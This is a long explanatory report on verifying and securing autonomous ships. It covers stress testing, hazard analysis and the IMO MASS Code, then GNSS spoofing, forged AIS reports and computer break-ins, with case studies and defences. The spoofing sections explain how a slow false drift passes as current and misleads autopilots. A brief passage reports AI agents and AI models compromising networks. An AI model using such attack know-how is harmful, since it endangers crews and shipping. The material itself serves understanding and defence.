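Testers can simulate thousands of encounters overnight without endangering anyone. They can also include parts from different companies through co-simulation, in which each company provides a working model of its own equipment and a coordinating program passes data between the models. The companies can keep the inner workings secret, so the testers may see only each model's inputs and outputs.

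Testing with random encounters is a slow way to find rare failures because most encounters are uneventful. Sitorus and colleagues instead use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program steers several other ships and earns rewards for causing a collision with the ship under test. It loses rewards for abrupt changes of course, because designers would learn little from a collision with a ship that zigzags wildly. Sitorus and colleagues found that the trained program worked in different traffic situations and when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

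This kind of search is good at finding flaws but does not measure how common they are. If the attacker causes 200 collisions in 1,000 runs, that does not mean 20% of ordinary voyages would end in a collision, because ordinary ships do not try to collide. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that the program is safe, since the attacker may not have been very good.

A formal proof covers every case at once. Engineers might prove that a program never divides by zero, whatever data it receives, or that it never chooses a velocity that leads to a collision, provided that the other ship holds its course and its position and speed are within stated limits. The collision proof no longer applies once the other ship turns. Someone could also have proved that the Navy's boat would always try to stay 80 metres from other objects, and the proof would have been correct. Proofs become harder as systems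 grow, and they are rarely possible when a supplier keeps the inner workings secret.

Hazard analysis can find a wrong specification before anyone writes the code. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The MASS Code lists the STPA handbook among suitable methods for assessing risk. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information flows back. For every control action on the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe, then look for what could cause that.

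| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The software orders no turn, although another ship is on a collision course |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | An operator enables autonomous mode while the boat is under tow |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software turns when the other ship has already begun to give way |
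| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software returns to its route before the other ship has passed |

Analysts using STPA could have found the weakness in the June test by asking what would happen if autonomous mode came on in the harbour. They can ask such questions without assuming that a component has broken, so STPA is better suited to wrong specifications and bad interactions than a list of possible breakdowns is. However, the analysts would have had to think of towing, and STPA does not estimate how often an accident will happen.

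### What the MASS Code asks of software

Chapter 10 of the Code sets out principles for software on autonomous ships and in their support centres. Each program should have a defined range of conditions in which it can work as intended, and nobody should use it for purposes outside the ship's approved plan of operations. Its makers and operators should test it throughout its life, and it should perform consistently in varied circumstances. Auditors should be able to trace responsibility for it to a particular organisation. Operators should be able to check the program's output at any time and override it quickly enough to limit the risk.

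The chapter also calls for software to be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". This is hard to achieve with a neural network, because its developers can document the training data and the tests but often cannot explain a particular answer in a way that an operator could check quickly.

Chapter 9 of the Code calls for detailed simulation, followed by tests of components, their integration and the whole system. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates. A software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability can lead to an additional survey, which addresses a weakness that the faulty generator update exposed.

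The IMO set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test hours. The company seeking approval agrees on the evaluation criteria with the ship's flag state. Few companies could collect 34 ship-years of experience before putting a ship into service. The Code instead allows a ship to begin work under a provisional certificate, for a set period and in a set area, with extra safeguards while testing continues.

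## False satellite positions and false traffic reports

An attacker can lead a ship onto a reef by sending its satellite receiver signals that produce a false position. This is a security breach in Scherer's sense, even though the attacker doesn't have to damage a sensor, alter a chart, find a flaw in the navigation program or enter any of the ship's computers.

### Why receivers accept false signals

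A GNSS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites, converts those times into distances, and finds the position and clock setting that fit them all. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are extremely faint when they reach a ship. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away needs only about a millionth of a satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal at the ship.

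Jamming blocks satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones that the receiver accepts, so it continues to report a position, but the position is wrong.

Spoofing works because the format of civilian signals is public and most of them carry no proof of who sent them. Military GPS signals, by contrast, are designed to be unpredictable and are therefore hard to imitate, according to Bhatti and Humphreys in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017). A spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna, Todd Humphreys explained in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*.

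Jamming can also make receivers easier to spoof. The navigation specialist Ramsey Faragher told Yachting Monthly that in areas of heavy interference, receivers lose the true signals, search for anything that resembles them, and start using the stronger false signals. He said most current receivers have no defence against this because they were not designed for electronic warfare.

### How one false position spreads

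The chart display and AIS are not the only equipment that depends on the GNSS receiver.

| Equipment | What it takes from GNSS | What a false position can do |
|---|---|---|
| Track-keeping autopilot | Distance from the planned track | Steer the ship off its track to correct an error that does not exist |
| Electronic chart | The ship's position | Show the ship in deep water when it is near a shoal |
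| AIS | The ship's position, course and speed | Mislead every ship and shore station that receives the reports |
| Radar display | The ship's speed over the ground, in some modes, and the coordinates of targets | Make the coastline appear to move, or misplace echoes on the chart |
| Satellite compass | The ship's heading | Give a wrong heading |
| Clock | The time | Give sensor readings the wrong time |

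Some equipment keeps working. Radar still measures the distance and bearing of other ships correctly, although GPS helps to regulate radar equipment, according to the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*. A gyrocompass uses the ship's latitude and speed for a small correction, but Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that even a position error of tens of kilometres would put its heading off by only about a degree outside the polar regions. The simplest autopilots hold a compass heading without GNSS, but a second program that uses GNSS usually sets that heading.

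On 4 May 2022, one of the three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began giving false positions in the Great Barrier Reef, probably because of a problem with its antenna. The error spread to the electronic chart, the radars and AIS, and the 225-metre ship came within 200 metres of a reef, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*. Comparing the unit's positions with those from the other two could have exposed the error. This check would be little help against a spoofer, because all three units would receive the same false signals.

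Operators ashore may be no better off, since their screens show the position that the ship's own receiver has calculated.

### Why a slow drift passes

Suppose a ship is e metres to the right of its planned track, and a spoofer shifts the reported position a further f metres to the right. The autopilot sees

reported distance from track = e + f

and steers until this is zero. At that point e = −f, so the ship is as far to the left of its track as the spoofer has moved the reported position to the right. The chart display shows it exactly on course.

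If f suddenly jumps to 500 metres, the innovation test described earlier will reject the new position. If f grows slowly, the software needs something else to compare the position with, and the usual choice is dead reckoning from the compass and speed log. But a speed log generally measures movement through the water, and the water is moving too. Ships therefore estimate the current from the gap between dead reckoning and GNSS:

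apparent current = real current + false drift.

A false drift of one knot looks the same as a one-knot current, which is common at sea. When the ship estimates currents, it can therefore mistake the drift caused by an attack for a real current.

### The yacht experiment

Bhatti and Humphreys tested a GPS spoofing device in June 2013 on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, whose captain had agreed to the experiment. The device, on the aft deck, received the real GPS signals and sent counterfeit ones towards the yacht's antennas above the bridge. As on any voyage, the captain tried to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of a planned line and corrected the course whenever the yacht seemed to drift.

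The false drift began at 0.5 metres a second, about one knot. Once the yacht was 200 metres off its intended track, the researchers raised the drift to 2 metres a second to make the attack easy to detect. At 700 metres they stopped increasing the error, and the yacht continued parallel to the intended track. The captain, Andrew Schofield, said that the crew on the bridge were "absolutely unaware of any difference" and that no alarm sounded, according to Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops*.

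Like the Royal Majesty, the yacht still responded to the wheel, but the researchers controlled where it went. An autopilot would have been just as easy to mislead. When Bhatti and Humphreys simulated a slow attack on a ship that steered itself, its average heading changed only slightly, and a crew could have blamed the change on wind or current.

The transmitter was on the yacht, so the test did not show that someone on the coast or on another ship could have controlled the false position as precisely. The yacht was also in open water, with no buoys or coastline nearby to check the display against.

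The researchers also designed a detector that could run in ordinary chart software. It applies the innovation test to GNSS positions at regular intervals, using predictions from the compass and speed log and allowing for plausible currents. The detector misses a slow drift if it checks too often, but if the interval is too long, the ship may be in danger before the next check.

The table gives the detector's calculated performance at the best interval, with one false alarm a month. The figures are for an attacker who chooses the drift speed that is hardest to detect within a plausible range.

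| Error that would endanger the ship | Chance that the attack gets that far undetected |
|---|---|
| 400 metres or less | More than 90% |
| 3 kilometres | About 67% |
| 7 kilometres or more | Close to zero |

The detector is therefore useful in mid-ocean but poor near a harbour, where a few hundred metres matter most.

Bhatti and Humphreys ran the detector on the yacht's recorded data after the voyage, with a danger limit of 200 metres and a check about every four minutes. They did five runs, each with a different starting time for the checks. The detector missed the slow stage every time, as they expected, because the error took only about seven minutes to reach 200 metres. It caught the fast stage in four of the five runs before the error reached 700 metres. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. A working log might have helped, but the calculated figures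 assume a working log and are still poor.

They doubted that any detector using the navigation sensors common on ships could reliably catch a subtle attack in time. They were more hopeful about comparing radar with charts, but noted that the two often match poorly even when nothing is wrong, so many crews do not trust the comparison.

### How common spoofing is

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) presents the first global measurement of large-scale spoofing at sea, based on AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. AIS broadcasts whatever position the ship's receiver calculates, so a spoofed ship's reports contain evidence of the attack.

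Their program first looked for impossible movements by each ship. It flagged reports that placed the ship on land, implied a speed above 60 knots or were more than 5 kilometres from the position predicted from the ship's earlier movement. It counted an episode only if at least 70% of the ship's reports in a 30-minute window were flagged. The program then looked for places where several ships had episodes at the same time, since a faulty receiver affects only one ship.

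This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of those studied, totaling 31,328 hours of false positions. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. The episodes formed 31 hotspots, and Raymaker and colleagues found strong evidence of spoofing in 22. Outside reports supported 13 of these. The other nine were new, and the only evidence for them is patterns in the AIS data.

Some patterns are hard to explain except as spoofing. Ships in the Black Sea appeared to travel in almost perfect circles, including the cruise ship Astoria Grande, which can carry 1,699 people. Ships off Gaza all seemed to jump to the same airport in Jordan, probably because of air defences aimed at drones or missiles. As a check, the researchers ran the program on 22 of the world's busiest ports where nobody had reported spoofing, and it flagged no more than 1% of the vessels at any port.

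The number of ships affected depends heavily on whether the count includes only ships with an episode as defined above (the strict count) or every ship with at least one impossible report (the loose count).

| Area | Ships in the strict count | Ships in the loose count |
|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 |
| Gulf of Mexico | 13 | 1,196 |
| Panama Canal | 9 | 559 |
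| Canary Islands | 7 | 403 |

The evidence for the Black Sea is strong by either count. It is less clear for the Gulf of Mexico, where only 13 ships met the strict test and the event took place on a single day. Still, almost 200 ships there made similar jumps at the same time, and the pattern appeared in separate data from the US government.

Raymaker and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because the method misses errors below 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour and attacks on a single ship. It would have missed the attack on the White Rose of Drachs for at least two of these reasons. The study is therefore good evidence that crude regional spoofing is widespread, but it provides almost no evidence of how often anyone quietly misdirects one ship. It also cannot identify who sent the false signals.

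Interference can also come from a country's own armed forces in peacetime. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS. One container ship's AIS briefly showed it moving at more than 100 knots. According to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), the Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. All the affected ships reached port safely, in clear weather. The Coast Guard publishes a schedule of such tests, but Haley and Goward thought many mariners might not have known about this one.

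### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The study had found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. The war made the spoofing much worse. Scientific American reported that within two weeks, thousands of vessels in the Persian Gulf had experienced interference. Screens showed supertankers circling on land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant.

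Humphreys told the magazine that an experienced crew would soon recognise such positions as false and could navigate by radar and eye. He was more worried about AIS. Normally, 130 to 150 ships a day pass through the strait, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest. A captain who sees hundreds of them circling in false locations cannot use AIS to tell where they are or what they will do next.

Humphreys was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible for the spoofing. The evidence on who was behind interference in general is more mixed. heise online's *Iran War* reported at least 30 clusters of jamming around the Gulf in March, for which nobody had claimed responsibility. It also said that US forces reportedly jammed signals too, to protect their own sites. The UT Radionavigation Lab thought both sides were probably interfering with GNSS.

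Interference was still widespread in November. A photo caption in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026), published by The National on 17 November, put the number of ships affected at up to 1,000 a day. That figure cannot refer to ships passing through the strait, because far fewer were doing so. An advisory of 12 November from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) said about 34 ships a day were passing through with US assistance, and independent tracking data showed from a few to at most a few dozen transits.

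A figure of 1,000 is possible if it includes ships at anchor and ships elsewhere in the region. JMIC counted about 165 vessels around Fujairah and Khor Fakkan alone, just outside the strait. But many of those would be the same ships each day, so the daily counts cannot be added together. JMIC gave no total for affected ships in its advisory, but confirmed that interference had increased in the Gulf and was continuing in the strait.

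### The grounding of MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia, 304 metres long, ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which relays warnings to merchant ships, had said several vessels in the Red Sea were reporting GPS interference lasting hours.

The ship's AIS positions were almost certainly false for part of the voyage. Raymaker and colleagues found that its false track ran along the same latitude as other ships' false tracks in January 2025, to the fifth decimal place (about a metre). Such a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same source probably affected all of them.

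The link between the false position and the grounding is less certain. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported that a captain at the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global had concluded from the available data that interference was the cause, and that another tracking company, Windward, agreed. Both companies sell services that detect such interference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed this. Sources also disagree on the port of departure, which Schuler gave as Marsa Bashayer in Sudan and W.E. Cox's *New Casualty* gave as Port Said in Egypt.

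AIS data can show that the receiver was wrong, but not whether the crew believed it. They may have steered by the false position, or noticed the interference and made a mistake while navigating without GPS. The ship's voyage recorder and the officers' testimony could show which happened. Spoofing is the most likely explanation, but the public evidence does not establish it.

### The collision of Front Eagle and Adalynn

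The case for interference is weaker for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided about 24 nautical miles off the United Arab Emirates early on 17 June 2025. Both ships caught fire, and the coast guard evacuated Adalynn's crew of 24. Front Eagle was carrying about 2 million barrels of oil.

Iran and Israel had begun firing missiles at each other a few days before the collision, and ships nearby were reporting more interference. Windward reported that Front Eagle had experienced sustained interference beforehand, and Lloyd's List also mentioned trouble with the ship's AIS.

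The UAE's energy ministry said that preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships as the cause of the collision, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) noted that the ministry did not link the collision to electronic interference. Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, told Lloyd's List that the collision was unrelated to the conflict and promised a full investigation.

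Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* asserted that interference "unquestionably played a role", but offered only possible mechanisms, such as a misled autopilot or a crew under extra stress. It also suggested an ordinary explanation, that both ships turned the wrong way while trying to avoid each other. Its best evidence was a video of AIS tracks showing the tankers turning towards each other, but those tracks are suspect because they came from GPS receivers in an area of heavy interference.

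Misjudgement and interference could both have contributed, since a false display may lead an officer to misjudge a situation. But radar would still have shown each crew the other ship's distance and bearing. The public evidence shows that there was interference before the collision, though its role in causing the collision is only suspected.

### Forged traffic reports

AIS reports can be false even when every satellite receiver works correctly. AIS receivers do not verify what they receive, so an attacker can report a ship that does not exist, and a crew can falsify its own ship's position.

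Crews that want to evade sanctions have a reason to falsify their own reports. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably doing this, again depending on the count. The tanker Hyperion, which carried Russian oil, reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal ones. Switching AIS off would have been simpler, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. The false reports are meant for people watching by satellite, since anyone nearby can see the ship, but an autonomous ship in the area would also receive them.

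Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots when an AIS report places another ship 2 nautical miles straight ahead, heading south at the same speed. The two would meet in five minutes. If the navigation software acts on the report, it will turn the ship right, as the collision regulations require. A 30-degree turn would take the ship half a nautical mile east in those five minutes. If the other ship does not exist, whoever forged the report has moved the autonomous ship that far with a few false messages, perhaps into the path of a real ship.

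The software could ignore any reported ship that radar does not detect. This would defeat the simplest forgeries, but it would also discard genuine reports from small fibreglass boats, which radar often misses. Slowing down and pointing a camera at the reported position would be safer, although a forger could then delay the ship as often as they liked.

A false position for a real ship is harder to handle. Let a and b be the true positions of two ships, and let f and g be the errors that a spoofer has added to them. The software calculates the second ship's position relative to the first as

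(b + g) − (a + f) = (b − a) + (g − f).

If both ships' satellite positions are wrong by the same distance and direction, AIS still shows each ship in the right place relative to the other, though both are wrong on the chart. But a regional spoofer tends to give every receiver the same false position, so AIS puts the two ships in the same spot when they may be miles apart. With a hundred ships nearby, a program that relied on AIS would calculate that its ship was colliding with all of them.

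Authentication in the new VHF data exchange system will make it harder to fake reports from a ship that does not exist, but it will not verify that a reported position is correct. A ship receiving spoofed satellite signals would still sign its wrong position, and Hyperion's crew could have deliberately signed a false one.

### Defences and what gets past them

Near land, a ship can find its position without satellites by matching radar to the chart. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this automatically. The program finds the position and heading at which the coastline on radar best fits the charted coastline, improves that estimate by measuring the distance to charted buoys and beacons, and compares the result with the GNSS position.

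The team used data from sea trials in the Danish South Funen Archipelago, added a simulated spoofing attack and reported that the program detected it in time. An archipelago suits the method because a coastline is almost always in view. Beyond about 20 kilometres from land, even long-range radar may detect nothing to match. A chart with a misplaced coast or reef would also cause the program to give wrong results. In addition, the researchers had to treat GNSS positions as correct when they calibrated their model.

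A ship can also check its satellite position by comparing the water depth with a map of the seabed. Bhatti and Humphreys cite research on underwater craft suggesting that a depth map with a resolution of 20 metres may be enough to find a position to within about 10 metres. But the seabed has to vary enough to be recognisable, and at the time good maps covered only a small part of the ocean floor.

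Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered authentication of its navigation data. Each satellite sends a code calculated from its data with a secret key, which becomes public only afterwards, when receivers use it to check the code. Forgers don't have the key in time to invent data that would pass the check, but they can still record genuine signals and resend them slightly late. The data would still be authentic, but every microsecond of delay would add 300 metres to the distance the receiver calculates. The codes also don't help receivers that use only GPS, or any receiver when jamming blocks the signals.

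Directional antennas can reveal spoofing by the direction the signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect this from tiny differences in when the signals reach each antenna. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this especially promising for ships, which have room for the equipment. Larger arrays can also block signals from a chosen direction, but an array of four antennas can usually block no more than three directions at once, so transmitters in more directions could defeat it. A jammer in the same part of the sky as the satellites the receiver needs could also defeat it.

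Inertial navigation needs no outside signals, so nobody can jam it by radio. Its sensors measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up to track the ship's movement from a known starting point. However, its small errors accumulate. A good system of the kind used in airliners drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, or about 300 metres in ten minutes, so it could easily expose a jump of 5 kilometres. But that drift rate is also about 0.5 metres a second, the speed of the slow stage of the yacht attack, so the system could not reliably distinguish that attack from its own drift. Navies have far more accurate systems, which cost much more.

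A ship could also navigate by radio signals that were not designed for navigation. The engineer Zak Kassas and his laboratory at Ohio State University use transmissions from mobile phone masts, Starlink and weather satellites. Kassas told Scientific American that his team had used phone masts alone to guide a vehicle for nearly 5 kilometres through deliberate GPS jamming in the Mojave Desert, with an error of a couple of metres. These signals are stronger than GPS signals and spread over many more frequencies, so they are harder to jam or imitate. However, the results are for a drone and land vehicles, and there are no phone masts in mid-ocean. A method that relied on Starlink would fail in an outage like the one that stranded the Navy's boats.

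Tasiemski's *An Imperative Case for eLoran* argues for this land-based navigation system. But somebody has to build and run its stations, and the US Coast Guard abandoned the older Loran-C in 2010. Ships beyond the stations' range could not use eLoran, and an enemy could attack the stations.

Most ships have few of these defences. Humphreys estimated that ships' receivers were about 15 years out of date. Some use only one GPS frequency, while an ordinary smartphone can use four satellite systems. A crew could carry a tablet with a better receiver, but insurers might refuse to pay for an accident if the crew had relied on unapproved equipment.

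A ship that detects an attack still needs another way to find its position. Once the software rejects GNSS, a ship far from land may have only dead reckoning, and an unknown current of one knot can put it a mile off course within an hour. British authorities have told shipping companies to plan for such disruption and practise the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). For an autonomous ship, the equivalent is a sea trial in which testers switch off its satellite receivers without warning and measure how far it strays.

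## Break-ins to ship and shore computers

An attacker who wants to spoof a ship's position has to get a radio signal to its antenna, but someone who breaks into the ship's computers can do it from another continent. The intruder may then be able to change the route, the engine settings or the readings on an operator's screen. Intruders have reached computers on merchant ships, but there is little public evidence that they have reached the ships' controls.

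### Ways in

Ships have two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles email, crew lists and cargo paperwork, while operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as engines, rudders and pumps. Shipping companies traditionally kept OT isolated, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Maritime Cybersecurity* that growing connections between the two expose OT to attacks that start in IT. An autonomous ship needs more of these connections because people ashore rely on data from its equipment and send orders back.

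| Way in | Why the ship needs it | What can go wrong | What should limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite terminal | It carries data between ship and shore | Old software or a leaked password lets outsiders in | Prompt updates, and logins that need more than a password |
| Maintenance access | Manufacturers diagnose faults from a distance | Somebody else uses the manufacturer's account | Access that the ship's staff allow for one job at a time |
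| Removable media | Crews and technicians bring charts and software aboard | A memory stick carries malware | Locked ports, and a separate computer for scanning |
| Software updates | They correct faults | An altered update installs an intruder's program | Digital signatures and tests before installation |
| Suppliers | They provide parts and services | One break-in affects many customers | Checks on suppliers, and fewer shared services |
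| Remote operations centre | Its staff watch and steer the ship | An intruder sends orders that look genuine | Limits on each account, and a way to cut the centre off |

Intruders can get in even through security equipment. In September 2026, the US Coast Guard and the FBI warned that state-backed attackers were exploiting weaknesses in a brand of firewall used on ships and in ports. Holt reports in *When the Hacker Comes Aboard* that login details for 74,000 of the manufacturer's devices had leaked, though most were presumably not on ships.

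Crews can load charts from memory sticks, and some radars use ordinary PCs with USB ports (Grispos and Mahoney, *Cyber Pirates Ahoy!*, 2022). Removing the crew reduces the chance that somebody aboard plugs in an infected stick, but control stations ashore have USB ports too. Maintenance access is another way in. A supplier updated a yacht's refrigerator without telling the crew, and an intruder could have used the same kind of access.

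A break-in at a supplier could affect the most ships. Li and colleagues note that an attack on one satellite service provider could hit an entire fleet, or several. Malware could also enter a component during manufacture and go unnoticed until the ship is in service.

### From an office computer to the rudder

If an officer on a ship with a small crew opens an infected attachment on a computer used for port paperwork, the intruder must still get past several barriers to change the ship's course.

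| What the intruder does | Barrier that should stop it | How the barrier can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a remote-access program | The computer runs only approved software | Somebody has turned this restriction off |
| Connects to the program by satellite | A firewall blocks unknown connections, and staff watch for unusual ones | Nobody reads the warnings |
| Takes over an administrator's account | The login needs a second proof of identity | Several people share one account |
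| Moves to the control network | The two networks are separate | A technician has connected them for convenience |
| Sends a new route or engine setting | The system accepts only authorised orders, and the master approves routes | The intruder is using the master's account |
| Waits for the ship to obey | Independent safety limits and a manual override | Both depend on the same network |

CyberOwl, a company that monitors ships' networks and sells protection against break-ins, found that two of these barriers had failed on a container ship. The ship's business computers had remote-access malware, and somebody had wrongly connected a cargo system to the same network. The cargo system calculated how to distribute weight on the ship, so false results could have affected its stability. CyberOwl's chief executive, Russell Kempley, told Holt that several barriers remained and that there was no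 evidence the attacker was after the cargo system. He said the malware was very common, but a credible path to OT was less common.

Whether the barriers can fail together matters more than how many there are. If each of the six independently stops 80% of attempts, the chance of getting past all of them is 0.2⁶, or about one in 15,600. But if one stolen administrator password opens the third, fourth and fifth barriers, those three count as one, and the chance rises to 0.2⁴, or one in 625.

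An intruder can also keep trying, unlike a loose wire. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.6% in the first case and 15% in the second. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent because intruders learn from failure. Still, based on this example, a separate password for the control network may add more protection than another firewall with the same administrator.

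### The Fantastic

On 12 December 2025, French intelligence agents searched the Italian ferry Fantastic at Sète, in southern France, while about 650 travellers waited for hours to board. The ferry's owner, GNV, had discovered a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate a computer from a distance. The company had started the investigation with Italian intelligence, according to Antonio Talia of the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

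The agents detained a Latvian and a Bulgarian crew member. Ferry Shipping News' *Case of Potential Cyber-Attack Emerges on GNV Ferry FANTASTIC* (2025) reported that the authorities released the Bulgarian, charged the Latvian and kept him in custody. The charges included conspiring to break into a data system for a foreign power. On 17 December, Italian police arrested a second Latvian on a vessel in Naples, which raised the possibility that the plot involved two ships. France's interior minister said foreign interference "very often comes from the same country", but officials did not name Russia.

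Accounts differ on what the malware could control. GNV said it had neutralised malware on "certain IT systems" without consequences, according to The Maritime Executive's *Second Seafarer Arrested in Ferry Malware Case* (2025). Arab News' *France probes ‘foreign interference’ after malware found on ferry* (2025) said the malware could allow remote control of the ship's "operating systems". That phrase may have caused some confusion, because it can mean either the software on an office PC or the systems that operate a ship. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *French authorities arrest man for installing malware on a passenger ferry* said the malware could have enabled control of systems "including navigation".

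The remote access trojan could have steered the ferry only if the infected computers had a network path to the bridge, and the public accounts do not establish whether they did. The arrests are good evidence of a serious attempt to get into the ferry's computers, but there is no public evidence that anyone reached its navigation equipment.

### What intruders have reached so far

None of the break-ins described here is a confirmed case of intruders steering a merchant ship. On 20 August 2026, Iran's Mehr news agency reported that a cyberattack near Gibraltar had left the VL Prosperity, a crude oil tanker bound for Texas, without communications for 30 hours. Mehr cited an unnamed crew member who said that hackers had also entered the engine-room systems, reduced the flow of cooling water and increased the engine's speed.

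The Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two ships in the Gulf of Mexico on 21 and 24 August after finding signs of break-ins to the ships' networks. The agencies did not name the ships, but gCaptain's *Authorities Investigating Cyber Breaches Aboard Two U.S.-Bound Ships* (2026) reported that a maritime security company had identified one to Reuters as the VL Prosperity. The agencies said there were no reports of disrupted operations or danger to the crews. According to a self-published article, *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the attackers did not appear to have taken control of the ships.

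There is good evidence for the break-ins, but the engine-room story is unconfirmed. If someone did reduce the cooling flow, the result would depend partly on how the engine was protected. An automatic shutdown like the Dali's could save the engine but leave the ship drifting.

The same article describes a claim by the crew of the gas carrier Vivit Africa LNG that attackers briefly controlled the ship's steam pressure and safety valves in September 2026. The trade publication that received the claim had not verified it. The Italian coast guard said only that the master had reported a malfunction in the cargo monitoring system and that its cause was unknown.

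Older cases include malware that badly slowed the computers of a ship bound for New York in 2019 but left its essential controls working. Grispos and Mahoney cite an oil rig whose positioning system carried a virus undetected for nearly 19 days. That virus did reach operational technology (OT), but they do not say that anyone used it to move the rig.

Counts of attacks are a poor guide to how often intruders reach the controls. The Coast Guard's cyber command recorded 42 incidents in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, but these covered the whole US maritime transport system, including ports. iTrust (2023), a cybersecurity research centre in Singapore, repeats a claim by the company Naval Dome that attacks on operational technology rose 900% in three years, but the figures it gives, 50 attacks in 2017 and 310 in 2019, amount to a 520% increase.

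Some attacks may also have gone unreported. Tam and Jones, in *Cyber-Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships*, say that companies have kept many quiet to avoid losing customers, and that poorly trained staff have probably mistaken some for human error. This is plausible, but unreported malware on office computers would not show that ships have been hijacked.

By late 2026, AI was making attacks on computer networks cheaper. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its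 hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. Both models had extra access because of a setup error and faced no active defenders. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. These findings concern networks and infrastructure in general, and public accounts of the break-ins on the Fantastic and the two boarded ships do not attribute them to AI. Cheap, persistent attacks could still threaten a shipping company that uses the same password for several security barriers.

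### How risk studies rank the targets

There are few confirmed break-ins, so researchers have had to estimate which parts of an autonomous ship are most at risk. Tam and Jones made an early attempt with a model called MaCRA, which they applied to plans for the Yara Birkeland, the Mayflower and a Rolls-Royce ship.

MaCRA has three axes. The first lists the ship's systems, their weaknesses and the harm an attack could cause. The second scores how easy the attack would be, from tier 1, which requires a state's resources, to tier 5, which requires little skill. The third scores the attacker's reward, also from 1 to 5. A system is high-risk if attacking it is both easy and rewarding.

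The scores depend on who is attacking and what the ship is carrying. Yara Birkeland might be worth nothing to a thief when empty but attractive to a terrorist when loaded with fertiliser. Removing the crew leaves terrorists with nobody to kidnap, but it also removes people who might notice an attack. Activists and competitors may also be more willing to damage a ship if nobody is aboard to get hurt.

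Tam and Jones added up the risks across all three designs and all types of attacker. The totals were highest for AIS, GNSS and the networks that connect sensors. A system with many weaknesses and many possible effects can get a high total even if no single attack on it is especially likely. The scores also depend on judgement, and where the plans gave no details of a ship's defences, Tam and Jones assumed they would match those of existing ships.

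iTrust's guidelines consider ships that people control from shore with nobody aboard. They examine four key systems: the shore centre, communications, the ship controller (which runs machinery, mooring, stability and cargo) and the navigation system. Li, Yousaf and colleagues (2024) published a peer-reviewed version the following year.

To score the risks, iTrust split these systems into components and matched each component with attack techniques from public catalogues run by the US research organisation MITRE. It then considered how likely each attack was, how much harm it could do and how easily someone could detect it. This produced more than 5,000 risk values, some of which are shown in the table.

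| Component | Low risks | Medium risks | High risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation situation awareness system | 427 | 32 | 2 |
| Ballast water management system | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| Radar | 604 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring and mooring server | 456 | 0 | 0 |
| Route and speed planning system | 454 | 0 | 0 |
| GNSS | 27 | 0 | 0 |

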